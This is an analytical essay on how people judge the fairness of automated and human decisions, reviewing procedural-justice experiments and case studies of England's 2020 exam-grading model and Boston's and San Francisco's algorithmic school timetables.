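In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker studied disputes that a third party decides, as in a court case. They distinguished control over the process, such as choosing and presenting evidence, from control over the decision. A defendant in an ordinary trial has a good deal of control over the process but none over the decision. Thibaut and Walker argued that people consider a procedure fairer when it gives them more control, largely because people who can put their evidence to the judge have a better chance of getting the result they think they deserve.

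Lind and Tyler (1988) argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* that people value being heard partly because they read a procedure as a sign of their standing in a group. An official who listens shows a claimant that she counts. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* by giving students a work target and letting some of them comment only after it was final, when they could no longer change it. These students thought the procedure was less fair than students who had commented beforehand did, but fairer than students who had no say did.

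If people value a hearing because it gets the facts to the decision maker, an automated system that takes in their statements accurately should do almost as well as a person. If they value it as a mark of respect, an automated system may be a poor substitute, although people might still credit the agency for providing the hearing.

### Procedure matters most to people who lose

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples and found that a fair procedure makes more difference to people who get a bad outcome than to people who get a good one. The ratings in this table are invented to illustrate the pattern.

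| Illustrative ratings out of 7 | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Bad outcome | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 2.4 | |

In this example, the procedure affects losers' ratings four times as much as winners', and the outcome matters half as much when the procedure is fair. If people had rated the policy at 5.5 before they knew their results, losing would lower the rating by 0.7 points under the fair procedure and by 2.3 under the unfair one. Most of the endorsement gap would therefore depend on how the agency had treated people.

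A likely reason is that losers look harder for flaws in a decision and want to know whether they can trust the decision maker in future. The rating scale could also explain some of the pattern, because winners who already give a 6 cannot go much higher, however well the agency treats them.

An experiment on automated hiring found a similar contrast. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, told 1,404 online workers that an algorithm would decide who got a paid job labelling pictures of dogs, but actually hired people at random. They described one of three algorithms to each worker. The first used only the worker's performance at labelling, the second added eyesight and age, and the third added the parents' occupation and income as well. The supposed accuracy rose with each addition, in one version from 73% to 82% and then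 95%.

Workers who got the job hardly cared which algorithm had picked them. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures were more positive about the second and third algorithms than about the first. Rejected workers who did not see the figures rated all three similarly. Each worker could also share a $1 bonus with the person who had supposedly chosen the algorithm, but fewer of these rejected workers did so if it had used their parents' income and occupation.

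Estornell and colleagues also asked 114 other people, who had nothing at stake, to choose between the algorithms. They strongly preferred the most accurate algorithm and thought it the fairest. They seem to have treated accuracy as proof that parental income was relevant, while some of the rejected workers apparently wanted to see for themselves what income had to do with labelling dogs. This is one way a rule can look fair to the people who choose it and unfair to the people it rejects, even if both groups are sincere. Rejection did not make workers less generous overall, though, since about the same share of hired and rejected workers gave some of the bonus away.

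### Hearings and reasons

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether a hearing is worth anything if the judge is a machine. In their first study, 1,710 Americans read about a man called John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost every time. The researchers varied three things:

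- whether a human or an algorithm decided;
- whether John had a hearing, which with the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words;
- whether other people could follow the reasoning and see how much each factor had counted.

On a seven-point scale of procedural fairness, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and understandable reasoning added 0.31. A second study, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, found almost the same benefits (0.29 and 0.30) and a somewhat larger penalty for the algorithm (0.58). The hearing raised the algorithm's score about as much as the human judge's, and any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

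In the second study, people rated an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned understandably about as fair as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter in practice, because many agencies cannot afford to give everyone a hearing with an official. But when the algorithm and the human both held a hearing, people still rated the human about 0.6 points fairer.

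The researchers also estimated why people thought the algorithm less fair. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about its thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had felt able to put his case for only 2%. These shares rest on strong statistical assumptions, but they fit Thibaut and Walker's practical explanation better than the idea that people mainly want respect. But the participants were judging someone else's case, and a person who has just lost her own might care more about whether anyone listened.

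An explanation of the particular refusal seems to help more than a general assurance that the reasoning is easy to follow. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move, a child's place at a bilingual nursery and an application for a master's degree. Each letter either said that the decision was automated or was signed by the official who had made it. The letters also gave different reasons. In the nursery case, one version said only that the authority had followed the regulations, and another gave the general rule for allocating places. A third added that the mother might have got a place if she had considered nurseries further away, and a fourth that the ones she had chosen were full.

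The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings, compared with a letter that gave no reason. The ratings use a seven-point scale and combine the fairness of the decision with the fairness of the applicant's treatment.

| What the letter added | Official decided | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
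| The rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule and the reason in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Giving specific reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, and reduced the human advantage from about half a point or more to about 0.2 points. In two of the three settings, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. People may assume that an official has thought about the case but want evidence of this from a machine.

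The first row is less encouraging. Telling applicants that the authority had followed the regulations raised fairness ratings by about a third of a point, although they would presumably have assumed this already. In the university case, when an official had made the decision, this uninformative statement raised ratings as much as the specific reasons did.

### A human in the process

Governments often promise that a human will be involved in automated decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate four ways of deciding where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Nobody learned the result of any case, so the ratings measure policy endorsement. The average fairness ratings out of 7 were:

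- 5.20 when an official always made their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's;
- 4.89 when an official decided without an algorithm;
- 4.84 when an official had the final say but usually relied on the algorithm alone;
- 4.64 when the algorithm decided and nobody could overrule it.

People liked the first arrangement partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Their dislike of the last one, the algorithm alone, had little to do with accuracy, because they thought it was about as accurate as the official alone. This conflicts with the bail experiment, in which doubts about accuracy explained more of the gap than anything else. Participants in that experiment had just read about a man who lost, which may have made them wonder whether the decision was correct. But the two studies also differ in their subjects and wording.

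Participants also said whether they would want each procedure for decisions affecting them personally and for the public. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found no apparent difference between the two. So the preference for a human in one's own case, which Hudecek and colleagues found for medical advice, does not extend to every kind of decision. But few participants can have expected to be resettled as refugees, so the personal question was rather artificial.

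The difference between an official who usually relies on the algorithm and one who works without it was small enough to be due to chance. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found something similar in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Among White and conservative participants, the fairness gap disappeared when a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the judge barely scrutinised it. In other groups, the gap only narrowed.

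Human oversight has not helped in every experiment. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations made people feel better informed and that a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but it found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. This may be because people who can already contest a decision have less need of a supervisor.

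### Being able to change the result

In all of these experiments, somebody else controlled the decision. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested what happens when people can change it. They asked 71 people, in 23 groups, to divide snacks and drinks with Spliddit, the website that Lee and Baykal had studied earlier. Participants kept whatever they received. They rated the fairness of the division first after seeing only the result, again after seeing how the algorithm worked and how many points everyone had given to each item, and a third time after trying out other divisions on screen and discussing as a group whether to change anything.

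Explanation alone had mixed effects. Some people learned that a companion had wanted the unpopular drink, and felt better about the result. Others learned that they had received goods worth far fewer points than everyone else's. The table groups people by how fair they first thought their own share was.

| Average fairness of own share, out of 7 | Result only | After explanation | After a chance to change it |
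|---|---|---|---|
| 44 people who first thought it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| 27 people who first thought it less fair | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Everyone (calculated from the rows above) | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |

This resembles the pattern that Brockner and Wiesenfeld described, since the procedure raised ratings most among people who were unhappy to begin with. But some of that rise would have happened anyway. If a researcher asks only the people who gave the lowest ratings to rate again, their ratings will tend to rise, because some were low by chance. The averages in the bottom row avoid this problem. Explanation lowered the average slightly, and the chance to change the result raised it by 0.8 points.

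Only five of the 23 groups changed their division. In the other groups, people seem to have become more satisfied with the same snacks. Some had tried every alternative and found none that was better. Others said that talking had helped, because they learned why somebody wanted an item or heard a companion offer to give something up. Participants were given the discussion and the power to change the result together, so either could explain the improvement. The study also had no comparison group that only rated the division three times.

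### Consent from people who lost a vote

*Losers' consent* means that the people a decision went against accept it as legitimate. Political scientists use the term mainly for elections, where the losing side has to accept the winner's right to govern. A similar problem arises in votes on policy, and *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing about other voters' lives makes losing easier to accept.

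In one experiment, 181 American online workers voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Separately, about half saw a display of other people's positions before learning the result. The four resulting groups, of 42 to 48 people each, had both the interview and the display, only the interview, only the display, or neither.

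The display showed a crowd of small figures, which an AI model had arranged from opposition to support based on their interviews. Participants had to open three profiles, one from each part of the range, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. On average they opened about four profiles and listened for six minutes. They then learned whether the proposal had passed. The votes were simulated, and every participant saw all three proposals decided against their stated view.

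Among people who had not been through the interview, seeing the display had large effects, raising trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how people had reached it by 0.77. Participants also thought better of those who disagreed with them. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose less, by 0.34, and the evidence for this was weaker. The display made losing more acceptable to participants but did not measurably change their own support for the policies.

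The interview had less effect. It made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust. It also reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18 among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If they are right, an agency that asks people for their views and then decides against them may gain less goodwill than it expects. One participant admitted judging by the result: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

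The experiment cannot show which part of the display raised trust. Participants who saw it heard personal stories, but they could also see that many people appeared to disagree with them. The others got only a short statement that the majority had decided, and several wanted to know the numbers. Evidence that the vote had gone against them might have raised trust without any stories. All the participants lost, so the experiment also can't show whether the display mattered more to losers than to winners.

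People who lose a simulated vote on the minimum wage lose no money. The losing side in a vote has also had an equal share in the decision and may win the next one. The Belfast claimant had no vote on whether she had moved abroad, which was a question of fact that a vote could not change.

### Appeals that do not help

An appeal is the usual remedy for someone who receives an unfavourable decision. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment on content moderation, where platforms remove posts or suspend accounts. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people thought the automated decision was, and how much control they felt. None of the appeal designs improved any of these perceptions compared with having no appeal.

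Participants' written appeals suggest why. Many argued that the decision was wrong, but others objected to the platform moderating such content at all, to the use of automation or to the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal about one post cannot settle these broader objections. It also only asks the company to reconsider its own decision, whereas the people dividing snacks could change the result themselves. Being able to appeal gives people little reason to feel more in control if they expect the company to ignore them.

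This finding conflicts with the 2023 experiment in which a chance to contest decisions made the procedure seem fairer. The results may differ because people trust some organisations more than others to take an appeal seriously, but neither experiment establishes this. A successful appeal still helps the person who made it, whatever people think of the system.

### What appeal records can show

Appeal records cover real losses, unlike most of the experiments. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, a form of public health insurance mainly for people over 65. They often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), an analysis of their records by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests, or 6.4%. Patients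 or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures do not separate decisions made with software from those made by staff alone.

The low appeal rate does not show that the patients accepted the other 88% of refusals, just as the low number of complaints about HMRC's benefit check does not show that people accepted its decisions. Some patients may have agreed with the insurer or found another treatment. But others will not have known that they could appeal, will have been too ill to do so, or will have expected to lose. Systems can also limit the grounds for appeal, as the system for exam grades in England did in 2020.

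A person may appeal because she trusts the system to correct a mistake, so an appeal does not always mean that she rejects it. One person whom Fulay and colleagues interviewed felt bound to respect a decision but free to protest against it. People who have given up on an agency may be less likely to appeal than those who still trust it.

The four-in-five success rate covers only the insurers' refusals that people chose to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help. Of every 1,000 refusals in 2023, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 of those succeeded. Nobody reviewed the other 883, so the appeal records can't show how many of them were wrong. If none were, the error rate among all refusals would be about 10%. If one in ten were, it would be 18%, and if half were, 54%.

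Even the 96 successful appeals do not all involve errors in the ordinary sense. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a document that was missing the first time, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Patients do not appeal against approvals, so the records cannot show which treatments the insurer approved by mistake.

The same problem affects online platforms in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints about their moderation decisions, and lets users take disputes to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision does not bind the platform. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms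 make far more moderation decisions than that, and the users who bring these disputes are unusually persistent, so the 52% doesn't show that platforms are wrong half the time, or that they are more accurate than the insurers.

To estimate the error rate for all decisions, an agency would have to have independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of cases, including those with favourable or unchallenged decisions. It could also ask the people in the sample whether they accepted the decision and, if they did not accept it but had not appealed, why not. Their answers would distinguish people who accepted a decision from those who were merely resigned to it, which appeal records cannot do.

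### Winning consent to a bad decision

If good treatment makes people accept decisions, an organisation could use it to reduce complaints without improving anything. Several of the experiments suggest this would work. A meaningless reference to the regulations raised fairness ratings in Germany, and a judge who barely looked at the algorithm's recommendation removed the fairness gap for many Americans.

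The experiment on votes is perhaps the clearest example. The researchers chose the crowd in the display to match a result they had fixed in advance. People who supported a proposal saw a crowd that leaned against it, and opponents saw the reverse. Some participants who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was rigged. The display increased trust in a result that did not deserve it. The experiment required this deception, but a dishonest organiser could do the same.

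Explanations can also lead people to blame themselves for an unfair result. After seeing how Spliddit had used everyone's points, some participants decided that they had chosen the wrong numbers. Seven found it hard to say they were unhappy, because the display showed that they had received something they had rated highly. Lee and colleagues describe this as an undesirable effect of the explanation, and anyone judging consent by the number of complaints would have overestimated it.

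One argument for these procedures is that perceived fairness has some value of its own. Chen and colleagues point to evidence that people are more likely to obey the law when they think legal authorities treat them fairly. They also accept that perceived fairness is not enough, since an algorithm that people consider fair may still be biased. Many procedures improve decisions as well as making them more acceptable. For example, the patients who won their appeals got treatment that the insurer had refused.

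It therefore matters whether a procedure gives people a real chance to find and correct an error. If HMRC had written to the Belfast claimant that it had followed the regulations, she might have been a little calmer. If it had written that the records showed her leaving from Belfast on a certain date and never flying back, she would have known what had gone wrong and could have replied that she came home through Dublin. Researchers could test whether a procedure helps people notice errors by giving some participants correct decisions and others wrong ones. If it does, it should raise acceptance of the correct decisions more than of the wrong ones. If it raises both equally, it is only making people more willing to accept a refusal, whether or not the refusal is correct. None of these experiments made that comparison.

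## Exam grades in England and school timetables in two American cities

In August 2020, exam boards in England issued grades that a statistical model had calculated for pupils who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic. Four days later, after protests, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades instead. Boston had dropped a computer-designed school timetable after similar protests in December 2017. Officials in both places had consulted the public first, so records exist of what people approved and how they reacted once they knew what they would get. The stakes were much higher than in the experiments, but nobody followed the same people from the consultation to the results.

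### What people agreed to in April 2020

The cancelled exams were mainly GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and largely decide university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, proposed a two-stage replacement. Teachers would estimate the grade each pupil would have got in each subject and rank the school's pupils in that subject from strongest to weakest. The exam boards would then standardise the estimates, adjusting them statistically so that pupils at generous schools gained no advantage over pupils at strict ones.

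Ofqual consulted the public from 15 to 29 April and received 12,623 responses. *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (Ofqual, 2020) analyses them, and the table gives some of its results. The percentages are of the people who answered each question, and the rest neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect teachers' grades and rank orders | 82% | 8% |
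| The aims of standardisation | 89% | 5% |
| Emphasise schools' past results, as likely to be fairest | 54% | 33% |
| Leave out whether a school's results were rising or falling | 45% | 27% |
| Leave rank orders uncorrected for possible bias | 64% | 17% |

Ofqual's aims would have been hard to disagree with. It wanted pupils to get the grades they would most likely have achieved, and it wanted to protect them from systematic disadvantage. It also wanted a common approach across subjects and a method that exam boards could carry out on time and that was, where possible, easy to explain. Agreement fell by 35 points when the next question described how Ofqual meant to achieve these aims. In all, 3,523 people opposed the emphasis on past results, but only 1,132 had answered the question about aims with anything other than agreement. Unless many of the method's opponents skipped that question,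 at least two thirds of them had just agreed with the aims.

Nobody had received a grade yet, so disappointment cannot explain any of this fall in support. Applegate and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ohio, where support for a three-strikes law fell when people were asked about particular cases. If Ofqual had asked only about the aims, it could have reported that nine in ten respondents backed standardisation, and the protests in August would have looked like a dramatic change of opinion.

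Agreement was lowest on leaving out schools' trajectories, mainly because 29% were neutral. Among parents, 33% agreed, 23% disagreed and over two fifths were neutral. Schools and colleges were much more decided, and 64% of them agreed. Some of the teachers who agreed thought their own school was improving and would lose out.

### Older and younger pupils

The pupils with the most at stake seem to have been the most doubtful. When Ofqual asked about collecting teachers' grades and rank orders, 78% of pupils in year 10 or below were in favour and 4% were against. Among those in year 11 or above, when pupils usually take GCSEs and A levels, 64% were in favour and 24% against.

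Being personally affected may not explain this, although it appears to, because many of the younger pupils probably had a stake too. Ofqual had first said that only pupils in year 11 or above would get grades, then proposed to include younger pupils who had entered for an exam early. These were the younger pupils most likely to fill in a long consultation form, and the plan would give them a grade they had expected to miss. Older pupils had always been due to get grades, so they were more likely to compare the plan with the cancelled exams.

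The question was also about teachers' judgement rather than the statistical model. Most critical comments were about ranking pupils, and one respondent thought it almost impossible to rank a group of strong pupils without bias. The older pupils' opposition is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, since at least some of them were objecting to a human decision.

### How one class got its grades

Ofqual called its method the direct centre-level performance approach in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), its technical report. (A centre is a school or college that enters pupils for exams.) In outline, an exam board would have graded an invented class of 20 A-level history pupils like this:

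1. It looks up the grades that the school's history pupils got in recent years. Suppose that 10% got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D.
2. It compares how this year's class and those earlier pupils did in previous exams. This year's class did slightly better, so the board improves the expected grades to 15% A, 35% B, 35% C and 15% D.
3. It applies these percentages to the class, which gives three As, seven Bs, seven Cs and three Ds.
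4. It hands the grades out in the order of the teachers' ranking. The top three pupils get As, the next seven get Bs, and so on.

If the teachers had estimated five As, nine Bs, five Cs and one D, eight of the 20 pupils would get a lower grade than estimated, and none would get a higher one. In a class of this size, the estimates don't affect the result, because the board uses only the teachers' ranking of the pupils. For very small groups, where past results are a poor guide, the boards relied wholly or partly on the estimates. The real method also included a national adjustment, which this example leaves out.

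If the model allots a school three As, the pupil ranked fourth gets a B, even if she is better than anyone who got an A there in previous years. Ofqual conceded the problem before it built the final model. In its decisions on the consultation, also called *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*, it said that a highly statistical model works at the level of the school and cannot reflect an individual who does better than the statistics predict. Psychologists treat uniqueness neglect as a fear that people have about machines, and that fear was accurate about Ofqual's model.

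### Results day

The A-level results came out on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Most pupils take three A levels, and if each grade had been lowered independently, 77% of these pupils would have had at least one lowered grade. Grades at the same school tended to move together, so the true share was probably between 39% and 77%.

Teachers' estimates were much more generous overall than earlier years' results, but the teachers weren't necessarily dishonest. Suppose a teacher has ten pupils, each with a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. The best guess for each is a B, so she submits ten Bs, although she expects only six pupils to get one. In an exam, four pupils would have missed the B and known that their own answers were the reason. A model that is right about the total also awards six Bs, but the four pupils who miss out have done nothing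 to lose theirs. Each can truthfully say that she would probably have got a B, so a model can get the overall results right and still leave many pupils with a reasonable complaint.

Pupils had few ways to challenge their grades. Ofqual had proposed to allow appeals only if the school had sent in wrong data or the exam board had made a mistake in calculating, assigning or communicating a grade. A pupil could not appeal against her teachers' opinion of her. In its decisions, Ofqual said it was still exploring whether schools could argue that the data behind their grades were unreliable. Otherwise it pointed disappointed pupils to an extra round of exams in the autumn, which was too late for a university place that depended on the August results. One university or college had warned during the consultation that pupils "may have no recourse after the event".

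Pupils demonstrated in London and other cities, and some chanted abuse at the algorithm. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way. Pupils would get the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms. In the invented class, all eight lowered grades would go back up.

The reversal defeated much of the purpose of standardisation, since pupils at schools that graded generously now kept their advantage. But it removed the losses, and the protests largely stopped. Pupils whose grades from the model were higher than their teachers' grades kept the higher ones, and nobody protested against those. This suggests that the main grievance was the lowered grades rather than the use of a model, although pupils who had gained from the model had no reason to complain about either.

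Critics also complained that the model treated poorer pupils worse, but the official figures are mixed. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall. The gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades was larger for better-off pupils at grades A and A*, and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. These comparisons use teachers' grades as the baseline, so they would not reveal a bias that the teachers and the model shared.

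Exam boards also use statistics in ordinary years. One board told Ofqual that the link between pupils' earlier attainment and their results was a well-established tool for setting standards. Pupils accept this without much protest, perhaps because they have sat an exam first. In procedural justice terms, the exam gives them a chance to put their case, which they didn't have in 2020.

### Whether people had changed their minds

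Many of the people who answered the consultation had predicted what would go wrong, so the protests are not clear evidence of an endorsement gap, in which the public would have approved a model in April and then rejected its results in August. One teacher feared that pupils who would have excelled would suffer because earlier pupils had performed poorly. The head of an academy trust, which runs a group of schools, called the system flawed and expected it to hurt those already at a disadvantage. Even an exam board that supported the method warned that a gap between teachers' estimates and final results might lead to more appeals, public criticism and a loss of confidence.

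A teacher with experience of assessment suggested that the boards show each school its statistical results before it submitted any grades, or publish the model so that schools could try it out. Schools would then have had time to explain the results to pupils and parents. The teacher thought that collecting the grades first would create a mystery that could erode trust.

The protesters had quite possibly never agreed to the method. A third of respondents had opposed it, and if pupils in general were similarly divided, opponents far outnumbered protesters. The respondents and the protesters were also mostly different people, since only 943 responses, or 7%, came from pupils in year 11 or above, while nearly two thirds came from parents and teachers. Respondents had chosen to take part, and Ofqual said that they did not necessarily represent any group. More than 70 identical responses came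 from people connected with one new school.

Some supporters probably did change their minds. The method had more supporters than opponents in most groups of respondents, and the government probably wouldn't have backed down so fast if they had all continued to support it. But they had agreed only that the method was likely to be the fairest for all pupils, which a person can believe just because the alternatives seem worse. They also didn't know that it would lower two grades in five, because Ofqual had not finished designing the model. A respondent who learned this in August had a reason to reconsider even if she had no children at school.

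The consultation is therefore good evidence that fewer people agree with a policy's method than with its aims, but weak evidence that even fewer agree with the decisions that method produces.

### A vote on Wednesday and a timetable on Thursday

In Boston, officials approved the aims of a new timetable one day before families saw what it meant for their own schools.

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools in a morning. If three schools need ten buses each, they can share the same ten when their start times are an hour apart, but they need 30 if they all start at 8:30. Giving many schools the same popular start time is therefore expensive, and Boston already spent over a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport. Most of the start times dated from 1990. The city had planned to rotate them among the schools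 every five years but never did.

By 2017, 74% of the district's high school students started school before 8:00 a.m., which doctors consider too early for teenagers, and 33% of its elementary school students finished after 4:00 p.m. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, who worked on the problem for the district at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), report these figures in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019).

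In a survey that began in autumn 2016, the district had first asked parents and staff to score every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. They tended to prefer times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. At one elementary school that opened at 7:30, only 17% of parents put that time first. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point on their index of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

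So the district stopped trying to satisfy individual preferences and looked for goals that people shared. From its meetings and surveys it drew four:

- let more high school students start after 8:00;
- let fewer elementary students finish after 4:00;
- give priority to schools with many students who have special needs;
- spend any savings on transport in the classroom.

The district also wanted to make these changes equitably. Families had asked for many of them. In slides from November 2017, Boston Public Schools quoted a parent who said that a 9:30 start was very late for a young child and that the late finish ruled out swimming lessons.

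### What the algorithm optimised

The MIT team's algorithm gave every possible timetable a penalty and searched for a timetable with a low one. Part of the penalty depended on each school's start time. A high school that opened at 7:30, for example, added a lot. The rest depended on pairs of schools, and was lower when the same bus could easily serve one school after the other. The district decided how much weight to give each goal.

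No computer could check every combination, so the algorithm started from some timetable, picked a school, and moved it to the best available time while keeping the others fixed. It repeated this with other schools until no such move reduced the penalty. Running the algorithm from different starting timetables and keeping the best result produced nearly optimal timetables in tests on invented districts. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, and its officials chose the one they preferred.

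The method could also penalise large changes to a school's existing schedule. But limiting disruption was not one of the four goals, and the chosen timetable involved a lot of disruption.

On Wednesday 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy that future start times should serve the agreed goals. The list of new times came out the next day. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that 105 of the 125 schools had new start and end times. Seventeen of them, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier.

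The timetable did well on the goals the committee had voted for. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. About 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, a 2019 essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. Under the old timetable, this was the most common slot only among white students, and only 39% of them had it.

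### The revolt

An online petition against the new times had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday and eventually reached nearly 9,000. Parents packed the next committee meeting, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the councillors welcomed later starts for high schools, but not at the expense of younger children. On 22 December, 15 days after the list came out, the superintendent withdrew it and said it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

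WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) found that many of the angry parents supported the policy's main aim, a later start for high school students, but did not see why their own schools had to move so far. Unless the city bought more buses, other schools had to fill the early slot that high schools left. Parents who wanted the high school change without the changes to their own schools were asking for something the city couldn't afford, though probably few of them knew this when they filled in the survey.

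WBUR collected two kinds of complaints about the plan. One kind came from families who objected to what it cost them, even though it had worked as designed for their schools. The Mendell Elementary School had finished at 4:10 p.m., and such late finishes were one of the problems the district had set out to solve. It would now finish at 1:55 p.m. Patrick Banfield, an attorney with a five-year-old son there, faced paying thousands of dollars for after-school care.

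Roy Karp had a different complaint. His three-year-old daughter, Lucy, had a chronic lung disease and used a feeding tube, and the family needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. Her school, the Henderson, taught children with serious medical needs alongside others, from kindergarten to the end of high school. The district wanted high schools to start later and had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, but the Henderson's start time would move from 8:30 to 7:15 a.m. Karp could accept all of the district's goals and still call this decision a mistake.

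Neither father could appeal. The district offered to write letters to employers, and listed after-school programmes and transfers to other schools, but it did not offer to recalculate any individual school's start time. Because schools shared buses, any exception would have affected other schools.

Many high school students and their parents, who gained from the new times, celebrated them online, so opinion seems to have followed outcomes to some extent. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier areas, but civil rights groups also opposed the plan. They argued that low-income parents had the least freedom to rearrange their working hours, which distributing start times equally does not change.

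#### Whether the algorithm was to blame

The Boston school district dropped the new start times produced by an MIT team's algorithm but kept the bus routes the same team had redesigned earlier that year, which took 50 buses off the road without making the average student's journey longer. The likeliest reason is that only the new start times affected when families had to get up and when they had to collect their children. The protesters' signs suggest that they also disliked a computer deciding about their children, and parents and students from the Boston Education Justice Alliance complained in a statement published by the Boston Teachers Union that officials had "resorted to an MIT algorithm" without being open about the process. But a dislike of algorithms would have counted against both plans.

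The algorithm may still have contributed indirectly. Officials who drew up bus routes by hand could hardly have rescheduled 105 schools at once, so they would have disappointed fewer people at a time. The algorithm also made the trade-offs stark, which, according to the Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), if anything worsened a fundamentally human conflict.

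The Boston evidence for a change of mind is even weaker than the English evidence. Parents at the Henderson, like those in the rest of the district, had overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but they got 7:15. The survey made their objection predictable. Families had agreed to general goals, and the only unanimous vote was by seven committee members, before the list came out.

Joichi Ito, an MIT professor quoted in The Regulatory Review, thought that people would have agreed the new timetable was better on the whole if they had understood its goals. He may be right, but a parent can agree that a timetable is better on the whole and still fight it because of what it does to her own mornings. Goodman also thinks the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however the city explained it.

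### San Francisco's second attempt

Delarue and Martin, two of the three MIT researchers, later got another chance to redesign a school timetable. In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with a new California law that required middle and high schools to start later by autumn 2022. The district's 133 schools had as many as 18 start times. In April 2021 it had a new timetable with three (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30). The timetable took effect that August and saved over $5 million a year in transport costs.

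The researchers now aimed for timetables that were good enough rather than the best. A simpler estimate of bus costs cut the time needed to produce a timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds, according to the business school UVA Darden, where Delarue now works. Officials could tick constraints in an online spreadsheet, see what became possible and try again. In this way they explored thousands of timetables, all close to the lowest cost.

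It is less clear how far families took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI systems for this kind of planning, attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded and includes parents among those who used San Francisco's tools. UVA Darden describes the tools as being for policymakers. If mainly officials used them, they may have led to a more acceptable timetable, but they did not give most families more say than families in Boston had. Boston had also consulted widely, reaching about 10,000 people and holding 17 community meetings.

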